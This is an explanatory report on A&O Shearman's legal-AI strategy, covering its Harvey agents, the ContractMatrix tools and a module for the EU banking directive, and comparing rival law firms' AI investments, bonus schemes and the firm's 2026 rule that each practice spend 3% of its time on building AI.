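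Lawyers had first used Harvey for background research and first drafts, which firms often give to juniors. The agents were meant for work that needs partners and senior associates but earns little. For example, a merger filing analysis takes many hours, but law firms often charge low prices for it to stay competitive. The firm expected the agent to improve its margins on this work, since a fixed fee stays the same when the work takes less time.

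The antitrust agent works out which competition authorities companies must notify before they merge, a question that arises in most large takeovers. Many countries require this notice, and each has its own test, usually based on the companies' sales. The agent reads the companies' financial data and covers more than 130 jurisdictions.

Suppose a manufacturer with worldwide sales of €4.6 billion agrees to buy a competitor with sales of €600 million. Under the European Union's main test, they must normally file with the European Commission if their combined worldwide sales exceed €5 billion and each sells more than €250 million within the EU. Together they sell €5.2 billion, and the buyer's EU sales are far above €250 million. But the target's accounts give only a single figure for Europe, €290 million, which includes Britain and Switzerland, so they don't show whether its EU sales exceed €250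 million.

The agent is designed to find gaps like this and draft a request to the company that has the information. Here it should ask the target for sales by country, which the EU's second, lower-threshold test also requires. When the target replies, the agent can finish the comparison and add the result to its analysis for the other jurisdictions.

An antitrust lawyer then has to check the work. The inputs could be wrong, for example if they come from the wrong year's accounts or leave out a company in the buyer's group. Some questions also can't be settled by arithmetic. A few countries' tests depend on market share, for instance, so a lawyer must first decide what the market is.

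This check is important because there are many jurisdictions, and one missed filing can lead to a fine or hold up the deal. If the agent were right 99% of the time for each of 130 jurisdictions, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole list right only 27% of the time. Harvey (2025) made a similar point about agents in general, noting that a system that completes 80% of the work at each of three steps completes only about half of the whole.

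Weinberg, Harvey's chief executive, said the agents used OpenAI's latest models. The firm's senior lawyers taught them to reason through a problem as a partner would, then judged whether the answers were good enough. The loan agent extracts terms from loan agreements and compares them across a portfolio, work that Filippo Crosara, a leveraged finance partner, called slow and dependent on experience. Wakeling said the agents did "in minutes what previously took several hours", but the firm published no test with the claim.

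### Selling the firm's methods to its rivals

The firm intended to use the agents itself and offer them to clients and other law firms. Customers would pay a subscription or a charge based on use, and A&O Shearman would receive an undisclosed share of the software revenue. The firm sells the licences for ContractMatrix and pays suppliers for technology, whereas its income from the agents looks more like a royalty on software that Harvey runs.

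A royalty would earn the firm little unless many customers used the tool. If Harvey charged £2,000 for each filing analysis and paid the firm 20%, the firm would earn £200,000 from 500 deals. That is slightly less than the £226,000 left for the partners from one associate's work in the earlier example, but the firm would have almost no further costs once its lawyers had finished their part of the design.

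In 2023 a technology chief at another firm had warned that law firms were giving away their competitive edge by helping Harvey. A&O Shearman was now deliberately sharing its methods with Harvey for a fee. This makes most sense for filing analysis, because a firm loses little by sharing a method for work that barely pays. It is harder to justify for loan review, because Crosara expected the agent to improve what the firm could offer its own clients, and that advantage shrinks if the clients' other law firms can buy the same agent.

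Wakeling thought the firm's position was strong because technology companies would find it very hard to build such tools without a law firm. He told Legal IT Insider that the firm would work through partnerships rather than hire large numbers of engineers, as a Silicon Valley start-up would. That keeps the payroll down but leaves the firm dependent on Harvey to run and sell the agents. By then more than 40 large organisations had signed up for ContractMatrix, up from five at its launch. The firm had no plans to publish the product's revenue.

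### Analyze and Vantage

The firm also added specialist functions to ContractMatrix. The first was Analyze, which checks a whole document against a playbook. A&O Shearman announced it on 22 July 2025 in *Analyze Is The New ContractMatrix Module* (2025). All of the firm's lawyers received access, and clients were to follow.

Suppose a company's playbook for confidentiality agreements limits the term to three years and rules out unlimited liability. A lawyer gives Analyze a draft from the other side with a five-year term. The software should find the clause, propose three years, and then check the draft against the other rules, and the lawyer reviews the result. Because the playbook already sets out what to check, a tired lawyer is less likely to forget something. Analyze is less help with unusual clauses that the playbook doesn't cover.

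Early users reported accuracy above 95% with playbooks written by experts. At 95%, a playbook with 40 rules would produce an average of two wrong answers per contract. The firm did not explain how users measured accuracy. It also gave no figure for playbooks written by anyone else, so it is unclear how much the experts contributed.

ContractMatrix Vantage, also launched in 2025, analyses large collections of documents. A&O Shearman has used it for a leading American bank to compare contracts with playbooks based on the bank's regulatory requirements. A bank facing a new regulation needs to know which of its thousands of existing contracts have a problem, which is a different task from improving one draft in a negotiation.

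The firm calls Vantage "lawyer-led", meaning that practising lawyers supply its content, tests and design, working with developers. Francesca Bennetts, a partner in the Markets Innovation Group, said in A&O Shearman's *AI leadership* that the firm was putting 20 to 30 years of its lawyers' legal and market knowledge into lawyer-led tools. She said some lawyers who had doubted AI became enthusiastic after seeing the results and began encouraging their juniors to use it.

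### A module for a new banking rule

Bennetts's main example was a Vantage module for the Capital Requirements Directive VI, a banking law that the European Union (2024) adopted in May 2024. Article 21c restricts lending by non-EU banks to customers in the EU. As CMS's *CRD6* explains, these banks must set up a regulated branch in the EU unless an exemption applies. The requirement takes effect on 11 January 2027 and does not cover contracts made before 11 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *CRD VI* (2026).

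Banks often sell loans to each other, so a bank in New York or Tokyo can become the lender to a French company without having dealt with it. The directive does not define "lending", so it is unclear when buying a loan counts as lending. In January 2026 the Loan Market Association, a trade body, discussed the problem with A&O Shearman, Clifford Chance and many large banks. The table simplifies the provisional views in the note the association published afterwards (LMA, 2026). It has two columns of answers because a purchase might count as lending to the borrower or to the lender that sells the loan.

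| What the non-EU bank does | Lending to the EU borrower? | Lending to the EU seller? |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a loan that the borrower has fully drawn | Arguably not | Probably not |
| Buys a loan from which the borrower can still draw money | Probably | Probably not |
| Funds part of a loan while the seller remains the official lender | Probably not | Possibly |
| Takes on the risk of a loan without funding it | Probably not | Possibly |
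| Takes a share under the American standard form | Possibly | Possibly |

If the seller is a bank, an exemption for lending between banks may apply. The answers may also differ between countries, because each EU member state writes the directive into its own law. Luxembourg's regulator, for example, must obtain written confirmation from the country's anti-money-laundering supervisor before it authorises a branch. Chambers' *What third-country banks need to do before January 2027* notes that the directive does not include this step.

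To answer these questions, somebody has to read each loan's original agreement, amendments and transfer documents, not just the bank's list of loans. The original agreement may name only an American borrower, while a later amendment adds a French subsidiary. The LMA also warned that national authorities may treat a change that increases a loan's amount or extends its term as new lending, so an old loan can lose its protection.

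A bank with 1,500 loans, each with an original agreement, two amendments and a transfer document, has 6,000 documents to review. At half an hour each, that is 3,000 hours, nearly two associates' annual targets. The directive may add to the work. Trade Finance Global reported that some banks could leave the affected markets and sell their existing loans, and each buyer from outside the EU would then have to ask the same questions.

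A&O Shearman's regulatory lawyers, finance lawyers and Markets Innovation Group are building the module together. The firm has not published a detailed account of who does what, but the regulatory lawyers would probably turn the directive and each country's law into questions with definite answers: whether the buyer is a bank from outside the EU, whether any borrower is inside it, whether any money is still to be lent, and when the parties signed or changed the contract. They would also decide which combinations of answers need a closer look.

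Finance lawyers know where to find the answers, for example that the amount still to be lent may appear in a schedule and that a new borrower may join through a two-page letter. They would also notice if a buyer had received voting rights, which could make a regulator more likely to treat the buyer as lending to the borrower.

To make this work on thousands of files, the developers have to convert scans into text, group the documents by loan, put them in date order and send the right passages to the model. They also need to link each answer to its source so that a lawyer can check it. To test the module, lawyers can review a sample of loans by hand and compare their answers with the software's. Each disagreement may come from a badly worded question, a missing document or an error by the model.

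Suppose a Canadian bank buys part of a loan in October 2026. The 2023 agreement names a borrower in Ohio, but a 2025 amendment added a French subsidiary, which can still draw €20 million. Software that read only the agreement would wrongly mark the directive as irrelevant. A well-designed module would combine the two documents, find the French borrower and the undrawn money, and send the loan to a lawyer. The lawyer would then decide whether French law treats the purchase as lending and whether the 2023 contract's protection extends to a new buyer.

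Bennetts said the firm had built and tested a prototype before clients asked for one and could now share the results with them. The firm bears the cost if few clients want it. Demand for reviews of existing loans may fall after January 2027, as demand for the firm's LIBOR and Brexit products presumably did once those deadlines passed. But new loan transfers will continue, and the lawyers could reuse much of the method for the next regulation.

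### Specialist tools and general models

The firm could spend months building a module like this, only for a new general model to do the job almost as well from a simple prompt. Harvey's history shows how quickly that can happen. In 2024, Harvey tested its specially trained models on BigLaw Bench, its set of legal tasks scored against what a lawyer would expect. It reported that they produced 74% of a finished, expert-quality piece of work, more than the leading general models did.

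Less than a year later, seven newer models, including three from companies other than OpenAI, had beaten that result when used in Harvey's software. In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89.22%, according to Artificial Lawyer's *GPT-5 Tops Harvey's BigLaw Bench Eval* (2025), and stronger models have followed. Harvey ran these tests itself, but it had little reason to exaggerate how fast other companies had overtaken its own models.

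Wakeling replies that chasing the latest model is a mistake. The firm can leave technology companies to compete over models and use its lawyers' time on material that works with any of them. Harvey's models lost their lead because the company had put legal knowledge into them through extra training. The loan module's questions, map of where to find the answers and sample of checked loans can stay outside the model, so when a better model appears, the developers can connect it, rerun the sample and see whether the results improve. According to Harvey's customer story, ContractMatrix already uses several OpenAI models as well as Harvey.

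Harvey reached a similar view, and in May 2025 it added models from Anthropic and Google because no single model was best at everything. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was very good at legal drafting but weak at trial preparation, partly because it handled the rules on hearsay evidence badly. A tool built for one task can use a different model for each step.

The firm's advantage should last longest in tools that depend on private knowledge, such as which terms banks accepted in its last 50 private deals or how a regulator responded to a client's question last month. Merger thresholds and the Loan Market Association's note are public, so a strong general model with a search tool can find both, and will probably need less help from lawyers each year to apply them. However, client confidentiality limits how much of its private knowledge the firm can build into a product for sale.

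Competitors can also add their own expertise. Anthropic's Claude for Legal has 12 plugins, most of them for particular practice areas. According to the investment firm Activant Capital, lawyers start by defining their playbooks, their drafting style and when to refer a problem to someone more senior. Activant saw the product as a way to connect other legal software, including Harvey, rather than replace it. But it also makes specialist tools easier for any law firm to build. Even if A&O Shearman is right that such tools work best, they may not give it a lasting lead.

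Chronicle.lu reported that demand for ContractMatrix AI services grew ninefold in the year before the November 2026 announcement. The firm gave no starting figure, and general models improved greatly over the same year, so some of the growth may have come from those improvements. A better test of the firm's questions and playbook would give the same model the same loan files twice, once with those materials and once with a short, sensible request from a lawyer. A&O Shearman has not published such a comparison.

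### The 2025 agents by late 2026

The firm originally expected to make the four agents available later in 2025. In November 2026, A&O Shearman's web page on AI still said that they "will be rolled out" within the firm and offered to clients and other law firms, in almost the same words as the original announcement. The page may have been out of date, since Wakeling's biography describes the agents as already developed. The firm regularly publishes usage figures for ContractMatrix and Harvey, but it has released no figures for the agents' users, customers or revenue. Chronicle.lu's account of the new strategy named Vantage and mentioned other tools for businesses, banks and law firms, but did not refer to the agents.

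On 6 May 2026, Harvey announced in *Built by Lawyers, Tailored by You* (2026) that more than 500 ready-made agents were live on its platform. It was also giving some customers early access to Agent Builder, which lets a law firm adapt those agents to its own knowledge and ways of working. Some of A&O Shearman's work may be among the 500. If the firm still receives a share of revenue from its agents, they now compete with hundreds of others on the same platform and with agents that rival firms build for themselves.

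## 2026: what rival law firms were committing to AI

By November 2026, A&O Shearman's partners had to consider rival firms' spending on technology as well as Harvey's Agent Builder. Thomson Reuters found that law firms' technology spending rose 9.7% in 2025, the fastest real growth on record. This is only a rough guide to what firms spend on AI, because the figure comes from a report on the American market and covers all technology, and Thomson Reuters sells legal AI itself.

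Some large clients were also buying less from law firms. The telecoms company AT&T had moved thousands of hours of legal work to an in-house AI unit and planned to cut its national list of law firms from about 30 to 18–20, according to LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026).

Kirkland & Ellis responded by setting aside money to build its own software, Freshfields by partnering with an AI company, and several other rivals by changing what they reward their staff for.

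### Kirkland's $500 million

On 28 May 2026 Kirkland & Ellis announced that it would spend $500 million over three to four years on its own AI tools. The Financial Times first reported the plan, and the firm repeated the figure on its website (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). Saunders writes in *Kirkland & Ellis has form for building its own technology* that the firm wants its lawyers to use one platform across their work instead of several separate products.

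Kirkland is funding its AI platform from its revenue, which was $10.6 billion last year. Jon Ballis, the firm's chair, expected to spend about $100 million in 2026 and "hundreds of millions more" over the next four years, according to Global Legal Post's *Kirkland to invest $500m building own AI platform*. Depending on how long the plan lasts, the $500 million averages $100 million to $167 million a year, or 0.9% to 1.6% of revenue.

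Kirkland's AI spending is not unusually large for its size. Goodwin (2026), a Boston-founded firm with revenue of $2.7 billion, has earmarked about $25 million a year to buy and develop AI products, also 0.9% of revenue. Goodwin hopes AI will free a million hours of its people's time each year for more valuable work, or about 1.5 hours a day for each of 3,000 lawyers and business staff.

A&O Shearman would have found Kirkland's plan much harder to afford. Spending $100 million to $167 million a year would take 6% to 10% of A&O Shearman's latest annual profit. Its partners give up far less money by committing hours that clients would not have bought, which may be one reason they chose to commit mostly time.

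Bloomberg Law's *Kirkland’s $500 Million AI Gambit Requires a Cast of Hundreds* (2026) gives the fullest account of who is building Kirkland's platform. A spokesperson said the firm's AI and innovation team had more than 180 engineers and data scientists. About 50 dedicated AI engineers were working in June, roughly 35 of them from outside partners and the rest from Kirkland. The spokesperson did not explain how the two figures relate, but the larger one may include people who also run the firm's other technology.

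More than 250 Kirkland lawyers, including about 100 equity partners, were also taking part, working in what the firm calls "AI Pods" and on "custom builds". Kirkland has not put a price on their time, which is one reason its $500 million can't be compared directly with A&O Shearman's total.

It is less clear how much of the money will go on hardware. LawFuel lists chips among the planned purchases, and Kirkland has advertised for a director to run on-site clusters of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. But the firm would not tell Bloomberg Law whether it had bought any.

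The first product came a week after the announcement, when Kirkland and Palantir, an American data analysis company, launched a tool for private equity fundraising. Bloomberg Law's *Kirkland, Palantir Launch AI Tool Targeting Fund Formation Work* (2026) describes it as a way to give more than 1,000 lawyers access to the expertise of the most senior ones. Fundraising is a sensible place to start because dozens of investors in a fund may each ask for special terms, and the lawyers need to know what the manager has accepted before and what other funds allow. A firm that has handled many funds has more of this information than its competitors, but its lawyers need to be able to find it.

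Kirkland has used its records like this before. Saunders recalls that almost ten years ago the firm was using CTRAN, a database of past mergers and acquisitions, to spot trends in deal terms.

Fund formation is also one of the four areas in which A&O Shearman and Harvey announced agents in 2025. A&O Shearman wants to sell its tools to other law firms, whereas Kirkland has barred the outside companies that work on its platform from doing the same with Kirkland's. Kirkland therefore keeps any advantage to itself, but has to recover the whole cost through its own legal work, by winning more of it, charging more for it or doing it more cheaply. It has neither confirmed nor denied that clients will get products of their own.

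Kirkland can change the language model underneath its platform without rebuilding the rest. This protects it if one AI company falls behind another, much as Wakeling's approach does at A&O Shearman. Kirkland would still be exposed if general models became so good that custom software added little. When Bloomberg Law asked what would make it reconsider the $500 million in that case, the firm didn't answer, and it gave no benchmark for the return it expects.

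### Freshfields and Anthropic

Freshfields, another magic circle firm, announced a multi-year agreement with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on 23 April 2026. Freshfields went directly to a company that trains its own models, whereas A&O Shearman had gone to a legal AI company that adapts such models in 2022.

Freshfields contributes lawyers, legal knowledge and many users to its collaboration with Anthropic (Freshfields, 2026). It had already given 5,700 people access to Claude through its own AI platform, and it committed to using Anthropic's products in all 33 offices. The Freshfields Lab, the firm's technology team, connects the models to the firm's stored knowledge and works with Anthropic to design agents for legal work, including legal research, contract review, drafting and due diligence (investigating a company before a client buys it).

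Anthropic contributes its models, its product teams, its legal department and early access to future models and tools. Its lawyers and Freshfields's plan to spend 12 months working out how the firm can use AI to deliver legal services to Anthropic, so Freshfields can try new methods on a client that wants it to experiment. Gil Perez, Freshfields's chief innovation officer, told Legal Business that the firm would get "a glimpse into the future" and could then take what it learned to other clients. Some of the methods may not transfer easily, because few of those clients will have lawyers who know AI as well as Anthropic's do.

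Freshfields' announcement gives no sum of money. Its only measure of progress is a roughly sixfold rise (about 500%) in use of Claude over six weeks. The firm did not publish the starting level, and such growth is easy to achieve soon after thousands of people first get access.

Anthropic may later sell the jointly built tools to other law firms, according to Global Legal Post's *Freshfields seeks to ‘co-innovate at pace’ with Anthropic partnership*. Freshfields has accepted this risk, which Kirkland refused. Its announcement doesn't mention a share of the sales, which A&O Shearman negotiated for its agents with Harvey. Freshfields clearly gains time. If it gets a tool or model several months before its competitors, its lawyers can learn to use it first, but that lead ends when the product goes on general sale, so the firm has to keep getting new products early.

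The arrangement is not exclusive for Freshfields either. The firm also uses AI tools built with Google's technology and was an early tester of a Thomson Reuters legal assistant. Other firms have made similar agreements. Dentons announced a partnership with OpenAI at the end of 2025 that gives it early access to models and technical help, and Ropes & Gray is developing a due diligence tool with OpenAI.

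### Bonuses for using AI

Shoosmiths, a British firm, first rewarded staff for how often they used AI. In 2025 it promised to add £1 million to the annual bonus pool if they sent a million prompts to Microsoft Copilot, a general AI assistant, within a financial year. The bonus was worth 1% of salary to each eligible person, according to City AM's *Law firm Shoosmiths ties bonuses to AI usage*. Partners' prompts counted towards the target, but partners were not eligible for the bonus.

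Staff reached the target four months early. David Jackson, the chief executive, concluded that such incentives "absolutely" work. But someone earning £50,000 would receive the same £500 whether they sent ten prompts or 10,000, and Copilot use might have grown quickly without a bonus. The prompt count also shows little about legal work. Shoosmiths told the Law Society Gazette that staff used Copilot for jobs such as checking emails and summarising, not for tasks that need legal training.

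In 2026 Shoosmiths set aside a second £1 million for staff bonuses and changed the condition for earning them. City AM's *City law firm Shoosmiths invests extra £1m in firm's bonus pot* reports that staff are now rewarded for gaining a certificate at one of four levels. The lowest covers what AI is, where it helps and what can go wrong, including hallucination and breaches of confidentiality. The highest is for people who use AI to shape the firm's strategy and client relationships. The new money therefore pays mainly for learning, and Shoosmiths funds the building of tools separately. *City law firm Shoosmiths launches Microsoft-led AI tool for junior lawyers* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that in June the firm launched a contract review system it had spent a year developing and testing with Microsoft.

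Since 1 May 2026, fee-earners at Simmons & Simmons, a London firm, have been able to count "meaningful" use of generative AI towards bonus recognition, according to Legal Business' *Simmons brings in new bonus scheme to reward ‘meaningful’ use*. Fee-earners are the staff whose time the firm charges to clients. The test is stricter because routine document summaries and standard training don't qualify. Simmons had little reason to pay for ordinary use, since Saunders reports that 87% of fee-earners had adopted the firm's own AI platform, Percy, within a year of its launch in late 2023.

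CMS pays individual employees a bonus of up to £5,000 for what they achieve with AI. It is open to staff in the UK and in the Central and Eastern European, Middle Eastern and Asia-Pacific offices that belong to the firm's UK partnership. Partners, heads of business services and people whose job is to develop AI are not eligible. According to Legal Business' *CMS becomes latest firm to incentivise AI usage*, candidates must be nominated, use AI regularly and have used it to do their job better, improve client service or share knowledge within the firm. The amount depends on the person's contribution and on how many others qualify. The first payments are due in December 2026.

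Adrian Bell, who manages CMS in the UK, said he was looking for new products and sources of income, not "counting clicks". An internal competition had already produced more than 400 ideas, and the firm spent six weeks developing five of them with the founder of a legal technology company. Bell thought CMS might sell some products to other law firms, as A&O Shearman does.

The maximum bonus of £5,000 is a small price for the firm to pay for a useful idea. It equals about 14 hours of fees from the newly qualified associate in the earlier example, who brings in £360 an hour after discounts and unpaid bills. The bonus may look less attractive to the associate, because CMS pays it separately from its bonus for billable hours. Someone who spends 60 hours on an idea presumably still has to make up those hours to earn both.

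### Counting AI work towards the hours target

Some American firms deal with this problem by letting lawyers count hours spent on AI work towards their annual target, even though clients don't pay for those hours.

Ropes & Gray has the most generous scheme. In November 2025 it began encouraging first-year associates to spend around 20% of their hours target on AI. The target is reportedly 1,900 hours, so this comes to about 380, which the press rounded up to 400. According to the Law Society Gazette, associates can use the time to learn the firm's AI tools, assess new ones, write prompts for client projects and experiment. The firm has since extended the scheme to trainees and newly qualified lawyers in Europe.

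Ropes & Gray also lets its more than 1,000 associates and counsel (senior lawyers below partner) count 100 hours of AI training and experimentation. A week after A&O Shearman's announcement, *Latham & Watkins devotes $1M to AI program for associates* (Robert, 2026) listed this among programmes that firms had started in recent months, so it probably predates the announcement. Latham's programme, which will share $1 million among associates who contribute to AI projects in 2027, came too late to influence A&O Shearman's decision.

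Goodwin set similar terms for its 2025 bonuses. Associates needed 1,950 hours, and Bloomberg Law's *Goodwin Procter Matches Cravath Associate Bonuses, Awards Staff* (2025) reports that 100 hours of "innovation work" counted towards that total.

A&O Shearman already had a version of this in the United States. Associates there needed 2,000 hours for a 2025 bonus, of which up to 100 could be "investment hours", according to Above the Law (2025). Work with the Markets Innovation Group counted toward the 100, but so did training, community work, management and winning new clients, so an associate who had spent 80 hours on those had only 20 left for AI.

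The table compares these terms with 3% of the same targets. It assumes that the 1,900-hour target reported for Ropes & Gray's new associates applies to all its associates.

| Scheme | Hours that can count | Share of target | 3% of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ropes & Gray, first-year associates | about 380 | 20% | 57 hours |
| Ropes & Gray, associates and counsel | up to 100 | 5.3% | 57 hours |
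| Goodwin, associates | 100 | 5.1% | 58.5 hours |
| A&O Shearman, US associates in 2025 | up to 100, shared with other activities | 5% | 60 hours |

All of these allowances are larger than 3%, but lawyers don't have to use them in full. A busy associate at Ropes & Gray can leave the 100 hours unused, and a partner with an urgent deal has good reason to prefer that. If associates used an average of 40 hours each, the firm would be giving about 2% of their time to AI. A&O Shearman's 3%, by contrast, is a minimum for each practice. A practice of 50 lawyers with individual targets of 1,600 hours would have to give at least 2,400 hours a year, whether everyone gave 48 hours or five people gave 480.

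The two firms' hours also have different purposes. Ropes & Gray's web page on AI describes its 100 hours as time for lawyers to master the firm's AI tools, on client work or otherwise. An associate could spend all of them getting much better at the job without producing anything a colleague could use. A&O Shearman's practices must use their hours to build tools. That is harder to do well, and it requires the senior lawyers whose time costs the firm the most. Ropes & Gray, by contrast, gives its largest allowance to the lawyers with the lowest hourly rates.

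## The November 2026 commitment and the 3% rule

A&O Shearman's partners agreed to commit $1.1 billion (£816 million, or about €1 billion) to AI over five years, and the firm announced the decision on 5 November 2026. Harris-Davison puts the commitment at more than 5% of annual revenue. Spread evenly, it comes to $220 million a year, or 5.9% of the firm's latest annual revenue of $3.7 billion.

Most of the $1.1 billion is lawyers' time, although some coverage made it look like a cash budget. Law360's *A&O Shearman Pledges $1.1B To AI Buildout Led By Lawyers*, for example, reported that the firm would invest $1.1 billion in AI. The firm had still not disclosed the cash share when LawFuel examined the figure five days later.

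Under the 3% rule, each practice must spend at least 3% of its time developing AI tools and services for its own area of law. Each practice head reportedly chooses how to meet the minimum, and the firm reportedly tracks the hours.

It is less clear how strict the rule is. Harris-Davison's headline says lawyers are "ordered" to give up billable hours, but the article itself says "expected", as does The Global Legal Post. An expectation gives the head of a busy practice more room to fall short.

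### Why the firm wants practices to build

Hervé Ekué, the global managing partner, presents the commitment mainly as a way to compete. In a statement published by Chronicle.lu, he argued that the leading firm will be the one that can apply excellent legal judgment quickly and consistently anywhere in the world. That is hard for a firm with nearly 50 offices. A London partner may know from recent deals which terms lenders accept, while an associate in Singapore with a similar loan has to find the right colleague and wait for an answer. If the partner's knowledge is put in a playbook that software applies to every draft, both offices start from the same position, though they also repeat any mistakes in the playbook.

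The firm also hopes to work more efficiently, reduce costs and give clients faster access to expertise. It calls the strategy a "firm-wide step change" in how it designs and delivers legal work and trains its people. David Wakeling, now its global head of AI, told Harris-Davison that the firm designs each AI product with the client. Wakeling also wants to talk to clients earlier about how AI could change the work, the relationship and "the economics".

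Tools could also help the firm keep knowledge when lawyers leave, because a tested playbook stays behind even though their contacts and experience go with them. In January 2026 Latham hired three of the firm's real estate finance partners in London, including the global head of that practice, and in March a seven-lawyer team left for Mayer Brown in Tokyo, according to The Global Legal Post.

The new strategy sets a minimum for every practice, including those whose partners would rather not take part. This is more unusual than investing a significant amount of lawyers' time in its tools, which A&O Shearman had previously said made it unique. That claim is hard to maintain now that more than 250 Kirkland lawyers are working on their own firm's tools.

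Some practices and offices have a head start. Patrick Mischo, who runs the Luxembourg office, told Chronicle.lu that its team already had tools such as FundsFlow DocMaker, Boards by A&O Shearman and AI Classifier. A team with existing products can use its hours to improve them, while others first have to work out what to build.

### "Time" or "billable hours"

Peacock, Chronicle.lu and The Global Legal Post report the minimum as 3% of each practice's time, which is probably the firm's own wording. Harris-Davison reports it as 3% of billable hours. The two measures can produce quite different amounts of work and different costs.

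An associate who works 2,100 hours a year might spend 1,600 on client work and 500 on training, administration and pitches. Applying the 3% rule to all of those hours would require 63 hours of work on AI tools, compared with 48 if it covers only billable hours. The broader reading could still cost the firm less, because some or all of the 63 hours could come out of the 500 non-billable hours.

Associates will care more about whether the hours count towards their annual target. If 48 hours count, the associate needs only 1,552 hours of client work, and the firm gives up £17,280 if it collects £360 an hour, as in the earlier example. If they don't count, the associate still needs 1,600 client hours and has to work about one extra hour a week, at no cost to the firm.

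Ropes & Gray counts such hours for its first-year associates, as the Law Society Gazette reported, and A&O Shearman counted some towards US bonuses in 2025. It is unclear whether hours under the 3% rule will count in every office.

A practice might also meet part of the minimum with work it already does. Lawyers have always written precedents, and many now write playbooks. If an antitrust practice spent 1% of its time on these before November and now counts the same hours as AI development towards the 3% minimum, only the other 2% is new work. Outsiders would need the previous year's figure to tell how much extra work the rule produces.

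Some of the hours may bring in fees. Chronicle.lu reports that the firm has won contracts to provide AI-powered legal services in several countries. If a bank pays lawyers to adapt ContractMatrix Vantage to its loan portfolio, the practice might count that work towards its 3% without losing revenue.

LawFuel considers the rule arguably more radical than writing a cheque, because it changes what counts as productive work for a lawyer. That is fair if the hours replace client work and the firm counts them equally when it assesses a lawyer's annual performance, but much too strong if associates do the work in the evening on top of an unchanged target.

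### Three specialists, or an hour a week from everyone

A practice of 100 lawyers, each with an annual target of 1,600 billable hours, has a combined target of 160,000. On the narrower reading, it must give at least 4,800 hours a year to AI. Its head could assign three lawyers to AI full time, or ask all 100 for 48 hours each, about an hour a week.

To see what 4,800 hours might produce, suppose the practice wants a tool that checks loan agreements against the terms its clients usually accept. The lawyers spend 500 hours writing the playbook. To produce correct answers to test the software against, two lawyers separately read each of 150 old agreements. At five hours a reading, this takes 1,500 hours. Six rounds of testing take 100 hours each, and updates take another 400 hours over the rest of the year. On these invented figures, the practice could build and maintain one substantial tool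 in 3,000 hours and have 1,800 left for a smaller one.

Three full-time lawyers would be good at writing the playbook and running the tests. They would learn where the software tends to fail, remember why they worded a rule a certain way, and deal with the same developers every week. They would also spend less time getting started. If 100 part-time contributors each need 10 hours to learn the system and attend meetings, that takes 1,000 hours, more than a fifth of the total. Three specialists who need 100 hours each would use only 300.

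However, three people can't know everything that 100 lawyers know. Some members of a loans practice mostly act for lenders and others for borrowers, and a few may specialise in ships or power stations. An hour a week from everyone gives the tool access to all of that experience. If 20 of the 100 are partners, that includes 960 hours a year from the people who have seen the most deals. The work also teaches every lawyer something about how the tools work, which fits the firm's aim of changing how it trains people.

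Specialists' knowledge also goes out of date. A lawyer who has spent two years away from clients may not know what lenders accepted last month. If one of the three resigns, the practice loses a third of its AI team and perhaps the only person who understands part of the playbook.

If three lawyers specialize, a few clients have to get used to a new lawyer and the other 97 lawyers carry on as before. If everyone gives an hour a week instead, no client loses much, but lawyers will drop that hour first when a deal is about to be signed. A lawyer who puts the work off for ten months has 48 hours to fit into the last two, and is unlikely to do it carefully.

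A mixture would probably be better than either. Two lawyers working full-time would use 3,200 hours, and the other 98 could share the remaining 1,600, or about 16 hours each. The two full-time lawyers would design the tool and keep it up to date. The others would read test agreements, a task that is easy to divide, and answer questions about the types of deal they work on.

Linklaters (2025), another magic circle firm, chose full-time specialists when it announced a global team of 20 "AI Lawyers". Some were outside hires and others were experienced Linklaters lawyers, and the firm planned a bootcamp for all of them on its strategy, its tools and how to manage change. The outside hires may know a lot about AI, but they will still need help from lawyers who have spent years on the firm's deals.

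Full-time work on tools could also reduce an associate's pay. A&O Shearman's 2025 bonus terms in the United States capped such work at 100 hours, so an associate who built tools all year would have missed the bonus. The firm would need different terms for specialists. It would also have to decide how they become partners, since associates usually make their case for promotion through client work.

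Practice heads have a financial reason to use junior lawyers, whichever approach they choose. The minimum is set in hours, so an associate's hour counts as much as a partner's, but an hour from a partner who charges £1,000 is worth two and a half times as much in fees as one from an associate who charges £400. The firm's argument for specialist tools depends on the knowledge of its senior lawyers, who designed the four agents it announced in 2025, yet a practice could reach 3% every year without including most of that knowledge.

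### Small practices and the central team

The rule will be harder for small practices to use well. A practice of 12 lawyers with the same targets has to contribute 576 hours a year, which is about a third of one person's time and less than a fifth of what the loan tool in the example needed. A group that small could write a good playbook for an existing product such as ContractMatrix, but it would struggle to build and test its own tool without going well beyond the minimum.

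A practice could combine its hours with those of another. The module for the EU banking directive already needs both regulatory and finance lawyers, and many clients' problems also involve several practices. In its July 2026 results, A&O Shearman described its business strategy as "sector-led", meaning organised around clients' industries. A tool for energy companies might need lawyers who know finance, construction, tax and disputes. If practice heads consider only tools that clearly belong to their own practice, the firm might never build the one its clients would find most useful.

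Across the firm, 3% of 4,000 lawyers' time equals the work of 120 full-time lawyers, or 93 using the lower published count of 3,105 lawyers. At 48 hours each, 4,000 lawyers would contribute 192,000 hours a year, about 60% more than the hours of free legal work the firm did in the year to April 2025.

Most of these lawyers will need help from developers. Wakeling's central group had 30 people when it worked on the 2025 agents, according to Legal IT Insider. Each member of a group that size would support about four lawyers if every practice appointed specialists. If every practice instead spread the work evenly, each member would support about 133 of the 4,000 lawyers, and even good ideas could wait for months.

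The firm could hire more developers, possibly with the cash part of the $1.1 billion. It could also give lawyers software for building simple tools themselves, such as Harvey's Agent Builder. That would shorten the queue, but somebody would still have to test the tools and stop two offices from building the same one.

### Appraisals and bonuses

Since the summer of 2026, A&O Shearman has reportedly taken the use of AI into account in appraisals and bonuses. The firm reportedly distinguishes between lawyers who create prompts and precedents that others can reuse and those who use AI only to speed up their own work. Chronicle.lu's account of the November announcement does not mention pay, and how much AI use affects a lawyer's bonus is not public.

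The distinction makes sense. Suppose an associate uses Harvey to write a research memo in six hours instead of eight. That saves the client or the firm two hours, once. Another associate spends 20 hours writing and testing instructions that help the model find unusual repayment terms in a loan agreement. If 60 colleagues each save one hour a month by using those instructions, the firm gains 720 hours a year. A bonus based only on billable hours would not reward the second associate for that work.

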